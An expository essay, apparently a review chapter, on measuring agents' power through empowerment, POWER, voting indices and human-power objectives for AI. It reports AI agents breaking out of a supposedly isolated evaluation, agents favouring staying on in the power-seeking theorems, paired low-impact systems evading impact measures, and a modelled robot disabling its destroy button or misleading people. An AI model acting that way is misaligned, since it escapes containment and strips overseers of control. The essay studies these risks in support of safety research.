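An agent's measured influence also depends on how far ahead we look. After a minute the moth has disturbed only a little air, but after a month it may have changed the day's weather on every continent. Its predictable influence does not grow in the same way, because nobody can predict what weather the flap will bring. Lorenz suggested that weekly average temperatures and total weekly rainfall may stay predictable for longer than the weather on a given day, so a measure with a long horizon might do better to use averages than daily readings.

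An agent's predictable influence can also grow over time if it acquires new means. If A can earn enough money in a year to buy the other seven lamps, it can affect 30% of the room today and 100% a year from now. A measure with a short time horizon would miss the danger of a system that gathers resources first and uses them later. If the horizon is very long, a modest agent would get credit for everything it might conceivably acquire, and differences between agents would start to disappear.

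### Tools, servants and copies

The boundary between the agent and its environment is also a choice. An AI system that can use a company's bank account has far more influence than the same system without it, so an analyst has to decide which tools the agent would keep. The choice is harder when it involves people. Suppose a caretaker operates the other seven lamps and does whatever A tells her. If we count her as part of the environment, A affects ten lamps and one person. If we count her as part of A, as we might count a switch, A still affects ten lamps but no people.

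Counting whatever reliably obeys the agent as part of the agent would be a serious mistake in a measure of power over people. The measure would stop counting the agent's power over a person just when that power was complete. It seems better to keep people in the environment no matter how reliably they obey.

Copies of an AI system raise the opposite problem, since each can look weak by itself. If ten copies each control one lamp, each copy has 1 bit of power and can reach two of the 1,024 possible worlds. If they coordinate as a single agent, they have 10 bits and can reach all 1,024.

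Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AI systems that have influence only in combination. To deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, one system calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser and the other calculates the vertical one. Each is designed to have a low impact, assuming the other is off. Under that assumption, its answer changes little because the laser will miss anyway. But both are on, and the laser hits. A measure that assessed each system with the other switched off would assign almost no influence to either, although together they deflect the asteroid.

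Armstrong and Levinstein intend this as a way to get useful work from low-impact systems, but they warn that a series of such systems could have a large impact together. They suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch that may leave other problems. When it isn't clear whether copies would coordinate, an analyst could calculate their influence both separately and as one agent, which would at least show how much the result depends on whether they coordinate.

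### The test environment and the world

A share also depends on how much of the world the denominator includes. A affects 30% of the lamps in its room, but only 0.3% of the lamps in a building with 1,000. For AI systems, the most convenient denominator is a test environment, because its designers can list everything in it. But they list only what they expect the agent to be able to reach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR. A share calculated over the intended test environment would have left those systems out.

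Using the whole world as the denominator avoids that omission, but nobody can list all the world's variables. Even if someone could, almost every agent's share would be close to zero. An agent that could cut off one country's electricity would affect only a tiny part of a list that also included the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation of Io. The number of people who would lose electricity is more informative than any share of the world, and it doesn't depend on how many other things we include.

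## Must a measure of power refer to goals?

The number of people who would lose electricity is informative partly because we know that people want electricity. Most of the measures so far count what an agent can change, regardless of what anyone wants. This gives an awkward result for agent C, which has almost as many bits as B even though the only pattern it can produce on purpose is the dark room.

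We could instead measure how well an agent's position would serve a goal. A single goal isn't enough, because if the goal is a dark room, D achieves it perfectly by doing nothing. The usual remedy is to average over many possible goals, which gives an agent's average attainable value.

Suppose each of the 1,024 patterns has a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others. An agent that can reach any of k patterns for certain will choose the most valuable one, which is worth k/(k + 1) on average. A scores 8/9, or 0.889, B scores 0.667 and D scores 0.5. C can leave the room dark or toss its coins, and tossing is worth about 0.5 because it averages over so many patterns. If the dark room is worth more than 0.5, C leaves the room dark and gets 0.75 on average. Otherwise it tosses the coins and gets about 0.5. The two cases are equally likely, so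 C scores about 0.625.

C now ranks below B and well below A, and its remaining score comes from being able to escape a dark room that is worse than average. D's 0.5 reflects luck rather than ability, as it did with the event average. If we subtract each agent's worst achievable result from its best, A scores 0.778, B 0.333, C 0.25 and D 0.

### From one reward function to POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of their paper on optimal policies, apply this idea to agents that act over many steps. They start with a single goal, in the form of a reward function R that gives every state a number. The optimal value of a state s is the most reward that any policy could collect from there, with later rewards discounted by γ:

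V*_R(s, γ) = max_π Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ).

Next they average V*_R over a distribution of reward functions to get V_avg(s, γ). In the 2019 version, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1.

This average has two faults. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect, so Turner and colleagues subtract the mean reward, E[R]. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of r at every step from the next one on is worth γr + γ²r + …, or γr/(1 − γ), so they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to get back to r. The result is

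POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V_avg(s, γ) − E[R]).

POWER is therefore an average reward per step, with near steps counting more than distant ones. In the special case of the lamp scores, A sets its lamps at the next step and they stay that way permanently, so its POWER is 0.889 for any γ. An agent with no choices has a POWER equal to the mean reward, here 0.5. An agent has the highest possible POWER if it can move to any state at the next step and stay there.

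Delay lowers the score. If an agent has to wait ℓ steps before it can choose anything, Turner and colleagues show that its POWER is

(1 − γ^ℓ) × E[R] + γ^ℓ × (its POWER after the wait).

With γ = 0.9, a five-minute wait reduces A's POWER from 0.889 to 0.73. A nine-minute wait would reduce it to 0.65, below B's 0.667 with no wait. So a higher γ, which gives later rewards more weight, can reverse a ranking. In an example from the paper, one position leads straight to two states where the agent can stay, and another leads to three such states after a one-step wait. With evenly spread rewards, the first position's POWER is 2/3 and the second's is ½ + γ/4, so the second has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3.

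As γ approaches 1, delay stops mattering. Turner and colleagues prove that, in this limit, if an agent in a deterministic environment can get from one state to another, its POWER in the first state is at least as high as in the second. The agent's choices can therefore lower its POWER by closing off options, but can never raise it. A's POWER today would already reflect any lamps it could eventually buy, so a regulator who wants to detect the purchase from a rise in POWER needs a lower γ.

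### Why not count states or bits?

A count of reachable states doesn't measure whether the agent can stay in them. Suppose one agent controls a lamp that stays on until the agent switches it off. Another controls a lamp that goes off by itself after a minute and can't come on again for another minute. Both agents can reach two states, and both have 1 bit of empowerment, but someone who wants light would much prefer the first lamp. With γ close to 1 and evenly spread rewards, the first agent has a POWER of 0.667 and the second 0.583. Turner and colleagues use a pair of environments with this difference to argue against measures of reachability.

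They have three complaints about empowerment. Someone must pick a horizon to calculate it, whereas POWER uses the agent's discount rate. In some environments, it also alternates between two values depending on whether the horizon is odd or even. And it depends only on the last observation, so it doesn't capture how choices along the way combine. In one of their examples, an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. In one version it can choose the two states independently, and in the other its first choice limits which final states it can reach. Empowerment is the same for both versions at every horizon, but an agent that wants a particular intermediate state and a particular final one may be unable to get both in the second version.

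Turner and colleagues grant that one could repair empowerment by measuring the information that flows from actions to whole sequences of states. The objection that empowerment requires choosing a horizon is also weaker than it looks, because POWER requires choosing γ. A better argument for POWER is that it handles chance as a user of the controls would, as C's score shows.

### What the agent can find

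Optimal value assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. One policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. In a talk posted on the forum LessWrong under the username TurnTrout, Turner describes someone whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Some sequence of twitches might incapacitate every soldier who sees it, so the person's average optimal value could be high even though they are about to die.

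He proposes measuring how well a given algorithm, such as one with roughly human abilities, would do if someone gave it each goal in turn. An appendix to a later version of the paper works this out for an agent that could end up in any of five states. Two of the states each require one exact action, and the number of possible actions has ten billion zeros. With evenly spread rewards, the agent averages 0.5 while it knows nothing and acts at random, and 0.75 once it has learned how to reach the three easy states. It would average 0.833 if it could find all five.

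Unlike the version with optimal policies, this version of POWER increases as an agent learns. But it also depends on a judgement about what the agent could discover. When an audience member asked how to tell which policies an agent could find, Turner suggested limiting its data or search time and said he had no clean answer yet. This judgement is harder to make for an AI system than for a person facing soldiers, since we have much less experience of what such a system might find.

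### Which goals go into the average?

In the discussion after Turner's talk, Habryka objected that averaging over goals requires first deciding how likely each one is. For example, if we sampled from strange goals that favour being unable to do anything, most agents would want to switch themselves off. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states, one can treat all states alike, which requires little information about which goals are reasonable.

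The lamp room has finitely many states, and the choice still matters there. The table gives average attainable values for four sets of goals.

| Possible goals | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern has its own value between 0 and 1 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Every pattern is worth 0 or 1, with equal chances | 0.996 | 0.75 | just under 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One lamp should be on, or one lamp should be off | 0.65 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
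| One particular pattern is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

The second and third rows are the earlier event averages, over all events and over events about single lamps. Wanting an event to happen is the same as assigning a value of 1 to every world in the event and 0 to every other world, so those averages already referred to goals. Goals about single lamps seem more realistic than goals that assign a separate value to every pattern, but goals such as "enough light to read by, and no light in the baby's corner" are more realistic still.

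Treating all states alike also makes the score depend, once again, on how finely the states are divided. Putting the 1,000-setting dimmer on lamp 1 raises A's score from 0.889 to 0.9998, because the calculation treats the values of neighbouring settings as unrelated, even when the settings are almost identical.

In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues no longer rely on independent rewards. They take any distribution over goals and swap the labels of the states in every possible way. If one position offers a relabelled copy of everything another offers, it has higher POWER than the other under at least as many of the relabelled distributions as it has lower POWER. For example, relabelling the goal of a fully lit room gives 1,024 goals, each requiring one pattern. A can achieve eight of these and B two. This is a more modest claim than a POWER score because it shows which position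 suits more of the relabelled goals, but not by how much.

### What random agents choose

Tarsney asks how well one can predict an agent's behaviour with the least possible information about its goals. He imagines a random agent, which maximises expected value according to values drawn from an unknown distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any range of values, and must give no weight to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. A measure of power helps to predict behaviour if random agents tend to choose the position that gives them more power by that measure, whichever distribution meeting these conditions their values come from.

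The inclusion ordering passes this test. It ranks one position above another if the first offers everything the second does and more. The larger set of options is never worse for an agent, because it contains whatever the agent likes best in the smaller one. Tarsney shows that for any extra lottery in the larger set, some goal and all goals close enough to it value that lottery above everything in the smaller set. Those goals have some positive probability, so a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller. It won't always do so, because many agents have no use for the extra options. If the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, a random agent almost certainly prefers it.

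Letting outcomes swap labels makes more positions comparable but weakens the prediction. Suppose a random agent can have either A's controls or B's. The two sets of controls offer nine different patterns in total, and if no two patterns have the same value, each is equally likely to be the best. Seven of the nine need A's controls, one needs B's, and the dark room is available with either. Counting the dark room as half, the agent takes A's controls with a probability of 7.5/9, or 83%, whatever distribution its values come from.

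That works because A and B involve no chance. In Tarsney's example with chance, the first option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the first option, it becomes (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is one of the two choices in the second. But an agent takes the first option if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and the second if it prefers outcome 2, so half of all random agents take each.

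### No complete ranking

All these orderings leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because if a ranking compares every pair, random agents will not always tend to choose the higher-ranked position.

For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and could be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 3/12, with the other nine at 1/12 each.

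| The agent's values | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the other nine 1 | 1 | 0.917 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the other nine 0 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

Suppose one position lets an agent rule out any one of ten outcomes, leaving the other nine equally likely, and a second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter, leaving the others at one in twelve each. An agent that only cares about avoiding one outcome prefers the first position, because in the second that outcome would still have a one-in-twelve chance. An agent that only cares about getting one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one-in-four chance instead of one in nine. In general, an agent prefers the second position when six times the value of its best outcome plus four times the value of its worst is more than the sum of all ten values.

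Both rows treat the ten outcomes alike, since the special outcome could be any of them. They rule out most other values. Tarsney's conditions forbid that, but they allow distributions that come as close to these as we like. So any ranking that puts the first position higher will be wrong about agents that want one particular outcome, and any ranking that puts the second higher will be wrong about agents that want to avoid one. Ranking the positions equally doesn't help, because agents would then have to choose each position equally often.

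If the values of outcomes are independent and evenly spread, raising the chance of one outcome is worth 0.568 and ruling one out is worth 0.545. This settles the question only if we assume that distribution, and not knowing an agent's goals doesn't justify choosing it over others.

B and C similarly show that averaging over goals can give a different ranking from counting how many goals favor each. Nearly all agents that want one particular pattern would prefer C's coins to B's switch, because the coins have one chance in 1,024 of producing the pattern and the switch usually has none. The average attainable value for such agents is still slightly higher for B, because the switch gives the few that want the room fully lit exactly what they want.

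Turner and colleagues found the same disagreement. In one of their examples, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to only 2/3, yet two thirds of goals favour northeast. So it is not true by definition that most goals favour positions with more POWER. Figures like these can arise if the agent can stay in the northern room or go on to the northeastern one, and from there stay or go on to a last room, with no way back. The agent can then end up in three places from the northern room but only two from the northeastern one. But a patient agent goes north only if it likes the northern room best, because otherwise going straight to the northeastern room is quicker.

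### What power-seeking theorems support

Turner and colleagues use their results to argue that capable agents would tend to avoid being switched off. In one example, an agent can stay permanently in any of eleven states, one of which represents being shut down. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown for 10/11 of the possible reward functions.

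Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that power-seeking theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. He distinguishes between power being useful for many goals, agents pursuing power, and agents pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem about options concerns staying switched on, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.

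Thorstad also doubts that counting relabelled goals tells us much about the systems people will build. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most relabellings of the correct moral values favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to insult, mug or murder her. He makes the same objection to an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent takes resources from regions it cares little about and uses them where it cares more. The designers set how much the agent cares about each region, and if they made it care a lot about the region where people live, it would bring resources there.

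Thorstad's most interesting objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. These states could be harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most relabelled goals would favour going in. Thorstad thinks defenders face a choice. If they say that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, they give up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive. If they accept that agents would go in, then people can easily make agents harmless by giving them access to Dreamland.

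Thorstad's other objections concern what agents will do, so they don't count against POWER as a measure of what agents can do. A bank's security staff, for example, would want to know whether someone could rob it, even if he is unlikely to try. But Dreamland is also a problem for the measure. An agent with 100 dream states to choose from would have a POWER of about 0.99, above A's 0.889, although it could no longer affect anything outside its own head. Giving similar states similar values, or giving values only to states of the outside world, could fix this, but either change requires deciding what the goals could be about.

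Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives agents randomly selected desires and finds that rationality biases their choices towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close some options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney quotes Gallow's further objection that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is of course useful, and the claim that it is useful is uninteresting.

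Tarsney answers that his results are elementary but not tautologies. They also imply that if one position extends another in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the first. An agent could be averse to seeking power in itself, but someone who knows nothing about its goals has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. This seems right, but designers do know something about an agent's goals, and Tarsney acknowledges that he has given no reason to think real systems' goals will be anything like random.

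Turner and colleagues' more practical answer is that rewarding an agent for cleaning rooms, making coffee or creating vaccines seems to favour staying switched on in every case, because a deactivated agent can do none of them. This argument does not need a neutral distribution of goals, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than catastrophe, since an agent can make coffee without taking over anything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that seeking power is a matter of degree. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, as it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the prior question of what it means for something to "promote" a goal, and argues that the dangerous conclusion is not supported whether promoting a goal means raising its probability or fitting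 it.

### Gaps or weights

Tarsney's result implies that a measure of power must either leave some comparisons undecided or use weights. The inclusion ordering leaves some undecided. POWER decides every comparison, but it needs a distribution over goals, and the choice of distribution can change the ranking, as in the third row of the lamp table, where B overtakes A.

Ranking positions by inclusion is closely related to ranking them by goals. A position that ranks higher by inclusion is at least as good for every possible goal, so no weighting of goals can put D ahead of A, B or C. The reverse is also true if agents can choose at random among their options, because any lottery missing from a position would serve some goal better than everything that position offers. Inclusion leaves two positions unranked exactly when each is better than the other for some goals. For example, A can light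 one lamp alone and B can light the whole room, so a numerical measure can rank one above the other only by giving some people's goals more weight than others'.

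## How is power measured when several agents act on the same world?

In the lamp examples so far, each agent has been alone in its room. But two people might share a stairwell lamp that has a switch at each end of the stairs, where flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. As long as one person leaves their switch alone, the other decides whether the lamp is on. Each controls the lamp completely given what the other does, so their shares of influence add up to 200%. The total can also be close to zero, as it was for the two AI systems that could deflect an asteroid only by acting together.

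The shares of an environment that different agents influence don't have to add up to one, because the same event can depend on several agents at once. So if an AI system influences 90% of an economy, people could influence any share of it, from none to all.

Tarsney gives the example of a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they would all go along with any other pizza that one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power, since each could be certain of getting any possible pizza. If there are three friends and four toppings, each friend can choose among 16 pizzas, which is 4 bits of influence. Their influence adds up to 12 bits, even though it takes only 4 bits to specify the pizza.

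One friend's power doesn't reduce the others' power here. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, because I can then get what I want only if you can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others.

### How often one vote decides

Voting is the best-studied case of several agents influencing one outcome. The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose in 1946 and the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965 independently proposed the same way to measure a voter's power. They considered every possible combination of the other voters' votes and took the share in which that voter decides the result.

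Consider a committee whose three members have 3, 2 and 2 votes, and which needs 4 votes to pass a motion. The other two members can vote in four ways. For the member with 3 votes:

- If both others vote no, the motion fails whatever she does.
- If only one of them votes yes (two cases), the motion has 2 votes without her and 5 with her, so she decides.
- If both vote yes, the motion passes without her.

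The member with 3 votes decides the outcome in two of the four ways the other two can vote, so her power is 50%. A member with 2 votes decides if exactly one of the others votes yes, since the motion then has 2 or 3 votes and needs his to pass. This also happens in two cases out of four, so all three members have equal power, although one has 43% of the votes and the others have 29% each. The extra vote makes no difference because any two members can pass a motion and nobody can pass one alone.

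The 50% is also Dahl's M, because if the others vote at random, changing any member's vote from no to yes raises the motion's chance of passing from 25% to 75%. Since the measure uses the voting rules instead of the voting record, a chameleon senator gets no credit for guessing the majority correctly.

The three scores add up to 150%. Analysts often rescale them to add up to 100%, which gives each member a third, but the rescaled scores no longer show how often each member decides the result. If the committee required all 7 votes, each member would decide the result in one case out of four instead of two, but the rescaled scores would still be a third each.

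The measure assumes that the other members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. This is sensible for judging a constitution before anyone knows who will sit on the committee, but it can be very wrong about a particular committee. If the two members with 2 votes always vote together, the member with 3 votes never decides anything. Small biases also matter when there are many voters. If 101 voters have one vote each, a voter breaks a tie about 8% of the time when each of the others has a 50% chance of voting yes, but only 1% of the time when that chance is 60%.

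### Fixed, responsive or hostile

Assuming random votes is one way to avoid predicting what the other agents will do. Three more common treatments give very different answers for the pizza. Suppose the friends settle any disagreement about a topping by majority vote.

| Treatment of the other friends | Pizzas that one friend can bring about |
|---|---|
| They keep their habit of deferring | All 16 |
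| They respond by voting for what they like | Only mushrooms and green peppers |
| They do whatever would thwart this friend | None for certain |

We get Tarsney's result if we hold the other agents' policies fixed, rather than their actions. If two friends have already voted for mushrooms and peppers and we hold those votes fixed, the third friend can change nothing. The model has to include the first two friends' policy of going along with any suggestion.

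We can let the others respond only if we know what they want. If they care mainly about the toppings, each friend can get only their favourite pizza. If they care more about avoiding an argument, their best response is to defer, and all 16 pizzas are available again.

If we assume that other agents will act in the worst way for the agent being measured, we don't need to know what they want. Oberman's guaranteed value makes this assumption about an adviser, which makes sense for an AI system whose motives are uncertain. The assumption is too pessimistic for other people in general. Nearly everyone in a city would score close to zero, because nearly everyone else could in principle combine against them.

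The extension of POWER to several agents, which Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner worked out in 2021, uses the first treatment. An agent's POWER is the best it could do against the others' current policies, averaged over its possible goals:

POWERᵢ = E_R [ max over πᵢ of V_R(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ].

Here R is a goal drawn at random for agent i, πᵢ is that agent's policy, π₋ᵢ lists the other agents' policies, and V_R is the resulting value. If the values of the 16 pizzas are independent and uniformly distributed, each deferential friend has a POWER of 16/17, or about 0.94.

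The same formula shows when one agent's power comes at another's expense. Suppose one person wants the stairwell lamp on and the other wants it off, and whoever succeeds gets 1 point. If both set their switches by coin toss, neither can average more than half a point, whatever they do, so their POWERs add up to 1. But if both always leave their switches up, which keeps the lamp off, the first could get a full point by flipping her switch and the second already has one, so their POWERs add up to 2.

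In any contest over a fixed total, the agents' POWERs add up to at least that total, because each agent's best possible result is at least as good as its actual one, and the actual results add up to the total. The POWERs add up to exactly the total only if no agent could do better by changing its own policy (a Nash equilibrium). So when skilled opponents want opposite things, one can gain POWER only if the other loses it. If they are making mistakes, each one's mistakes add to the other's POWER, and both can have a lot of it.

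### An assistant and a bystander

Helping one person can reduce another person's power even if nobody is hostile. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three simulated agents on a 5 × 5 grid containing walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when one arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. An assistant moves boxes and learns to help the user. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained the assistant by rewarding it either for increasing the user's empowerment or for inferring the user's goal and helping with it.

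Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's empowerment as how much information its next three actions give about the state that follows, given how the other agents behave. Unlike the original definition, theirs doesn't take the maximum over the bystander's policies. They add this up over each run, giving later steps less weight. If the total is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random, they say the assistant disempowers the bystander. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which this happened.

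| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the assistant's objective matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and uses freezing to remove it. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves randomly when calculating the user's empowerment, so it already accounts for those movements and has less reason to stop them.

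Some of the other percentages are harder to interpret. Any fall in the bystander's empowerment counts, however small, and an assistant with random effects on the bystander might lower it in about half of all layouts. The results also depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission, but the bystander would have been no more empowered with an assistant that did nothing.

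In the clearest cases, the assistant actively interferes. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. Both assistants had learned to increase the user's empowerment and had no information about the bystander's goal.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Weighting the two equally was arbitrary, and with many bystanders an assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take.

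They argue that measures of reachability can miss this kind of loss, because a state can remain accessible through someone else's actions. Suppose a caretaker decides each evening whether to light a lamp, and an assistant then puts the lamp on a timer that ignores her switch. The lamp still goes on and off, so the probability of ever reaching either state remains 1. Her empowerment over the lamp falls from 1 bit to 0, because nothing she does affects it. A stricter measure of reachability, based on whether she can have the lamp on at a particular time, could detect the loss. The objection therefore applies mainly to measures based only on whether a state will ever occur.

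### Empowerment in groups

The bystander in these tests follows a fixed rule. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, let every agent adjust to the others. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions are noise that interferes with the signal. If the signal has strength S, ordinary noise has strength N and interference has strength I, the empowerment over a single quantity is

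½ log₂(1 + S/(N + I)).

An agent with S = 3 and N = 1 has 1 bit of power when it acts alone. If another agent adds interference of strength 2, the first agent's power falls to half a bit. Shah and colleagues calculate each agent's best mixture of actions given the mixtures of all the others, and repeat this until no agent's mixture changes. The agents are then at a Nash equilibrium. For systems with complicated dynamics, they assume that the effect of a small action is proportional to its size.

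In the smallest test, an elastic tendon connects the tips of two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own. When both agents try to increase their own empowerment, a much stronger agent tends to hold its pendulum upright while the tendon restrains the other. If the agents are similarly strong, both pendulums can end up upright, but each agent usually has less empowerment than a dominant one would. When the right-hand agent instead tries to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum gets upright in many cases where the left-hand agent was too weak to raise it alone.

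The second test uses 125 agents that move like a flock, each tending to turn in the same direction as its neighbours. When no agent pursues empowerment, the flock soon moves in a single direction, and average empowerment falls because each agent has little control over its own heading. When every agent tries to increase its own empowerment, the average stays much higher and the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. So the total empowerment in a group isn't fixed, and a shared habit can reduce it for everyone.

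These scores measure little of an agent's power over other agents, because each agent's empowerment covers only its own angle or heading. In another test, 99 members of a flock of 100 increased the empowerment of a single leader, who moved against the flock while the others lined up with each other. The leader's score doesn't reflect their reduced freedom. Shah and colleagues say that empowerment could in principle measure influence over others too, but leave this to later work.

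### Power as the number of goals a person can attain

People gain little from influence over the state of the world if they don't know how to use it to get what they want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a measure of power that depends on what people can attain given their knowledge, habits and mistakes. They intend it as an objective for an AI system.

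The calculation starts with a long list of goals that a person might have, each of which is a set of states. For each goal g, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable results count for more. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which gives four goals a probability of one half each, is worth 0.

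This largely solves the problem of agent C in the lamp room. If each final pattern is a separate goal, A has 3 bits and B has 1, as with empowerment. C has a 1 in 1,024 chance of attaining any pattern except the dark room, so its power falls from 0.994 bits to about 0.001.

The person's expectations affect the robot's estimate of V(g). The robot assumes that people choose their actions based on what they believe others will do, then calculates how well those actions would succeed given what the robot itself predicts others will do. One of the friends might want pineapple but never ask for it because they expect the others to refuse. If every friend stays silent for this reason, the group always orders mushrooms and peppers, and each friend has 0 bits instead of 4, even though the others would have agreed to anything.

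The 2025 model assumes that people expect the worst of any action the robot hasn't ruled out. It combines two treatments of other agents, because people plan for the worst but the score uses what the robot will do. This gives the robot a reason to make commitments. For example, a person facing unlabelled buttons has to assume that any of them might do harm, so labelling the buttons lets the person use the robot for many more goals.

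The robot then combines everyone's power. In a revised version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ W_h),

where h runs over people and ξ determines how much the robot dislikes inequality. They also penalise uncertainty and large variations over time. Their argument is axiomatic, meaning that they state properties a measure should have and prove which formulas have them. One of these is that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should increase the total.

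With a high enough ξ, gains for other people can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit of choice. With ξ = 1, the value used in 2025, no gain for one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0, but gains for two others can. For example, if three people have 1 bit each, the sum in the formula is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the sum falls to 1.25, so P increases. In general, gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 others can't make up for the loss. Protecting one person against gains for eight billion others would require ξ to be about 33.

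### How a robot that maximises human power behaves

The first experiment was very small. A robot and a simulated person shared a grid, with a locked door between the person and some of the squares. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a useful proof of concept, but the experiment didn't test trade-offs between people because only one person was present.

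The other results come from analysing simple models. One is that the robot would limit how many options it offers, because a person who makes mistakes may pick the wrong one from a long menu. The limit is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. Heitzig and Potham say that this avoids overwhelming people, but 19 options is still a long menu. Under their model of mistakes, the person would pick the intended option only 53% of the time.

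The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts success by a factor of 0.99 for each step of delay. If the robot obeys immediately, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly because of the extra delay. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask, because the standard measure ignores human mistakes.

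Some of the incentives are more worrying. In a model where the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either, it disables the destroy button under most combinations of assumptions, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to people. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are too likely to use one of the buttons or rely too heavily on its help. These choices depend on the robot's own estimate of how useful it is, so a robot that overestimated its usefulness would have more reason to prevent people from stopping it.

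Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot may have other incentives, but don't prove it. The robot might mislead people about each other if false beliefs would help them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since the robot would produce them only when they increased human power by its measure. That reassurance is weak if the measure leaves something out. They propose penalising the robot when people's beliefs about others differ from the robot's model, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

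The measure doesn't account for people's dependence on the robot. It calculates what people can attain if the robot keeps following its own policy, so someone who can do everything with a helpful robot but nothing without it scores high. Oberman's guaranteed value would be low for the same person, because the robot could change its behaviour. Heitzig and Potham mention that this might be fixed by making the robot assume there is a small chance that it will start acting randomly or minimising human power.

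### From attained goals to bits of influence

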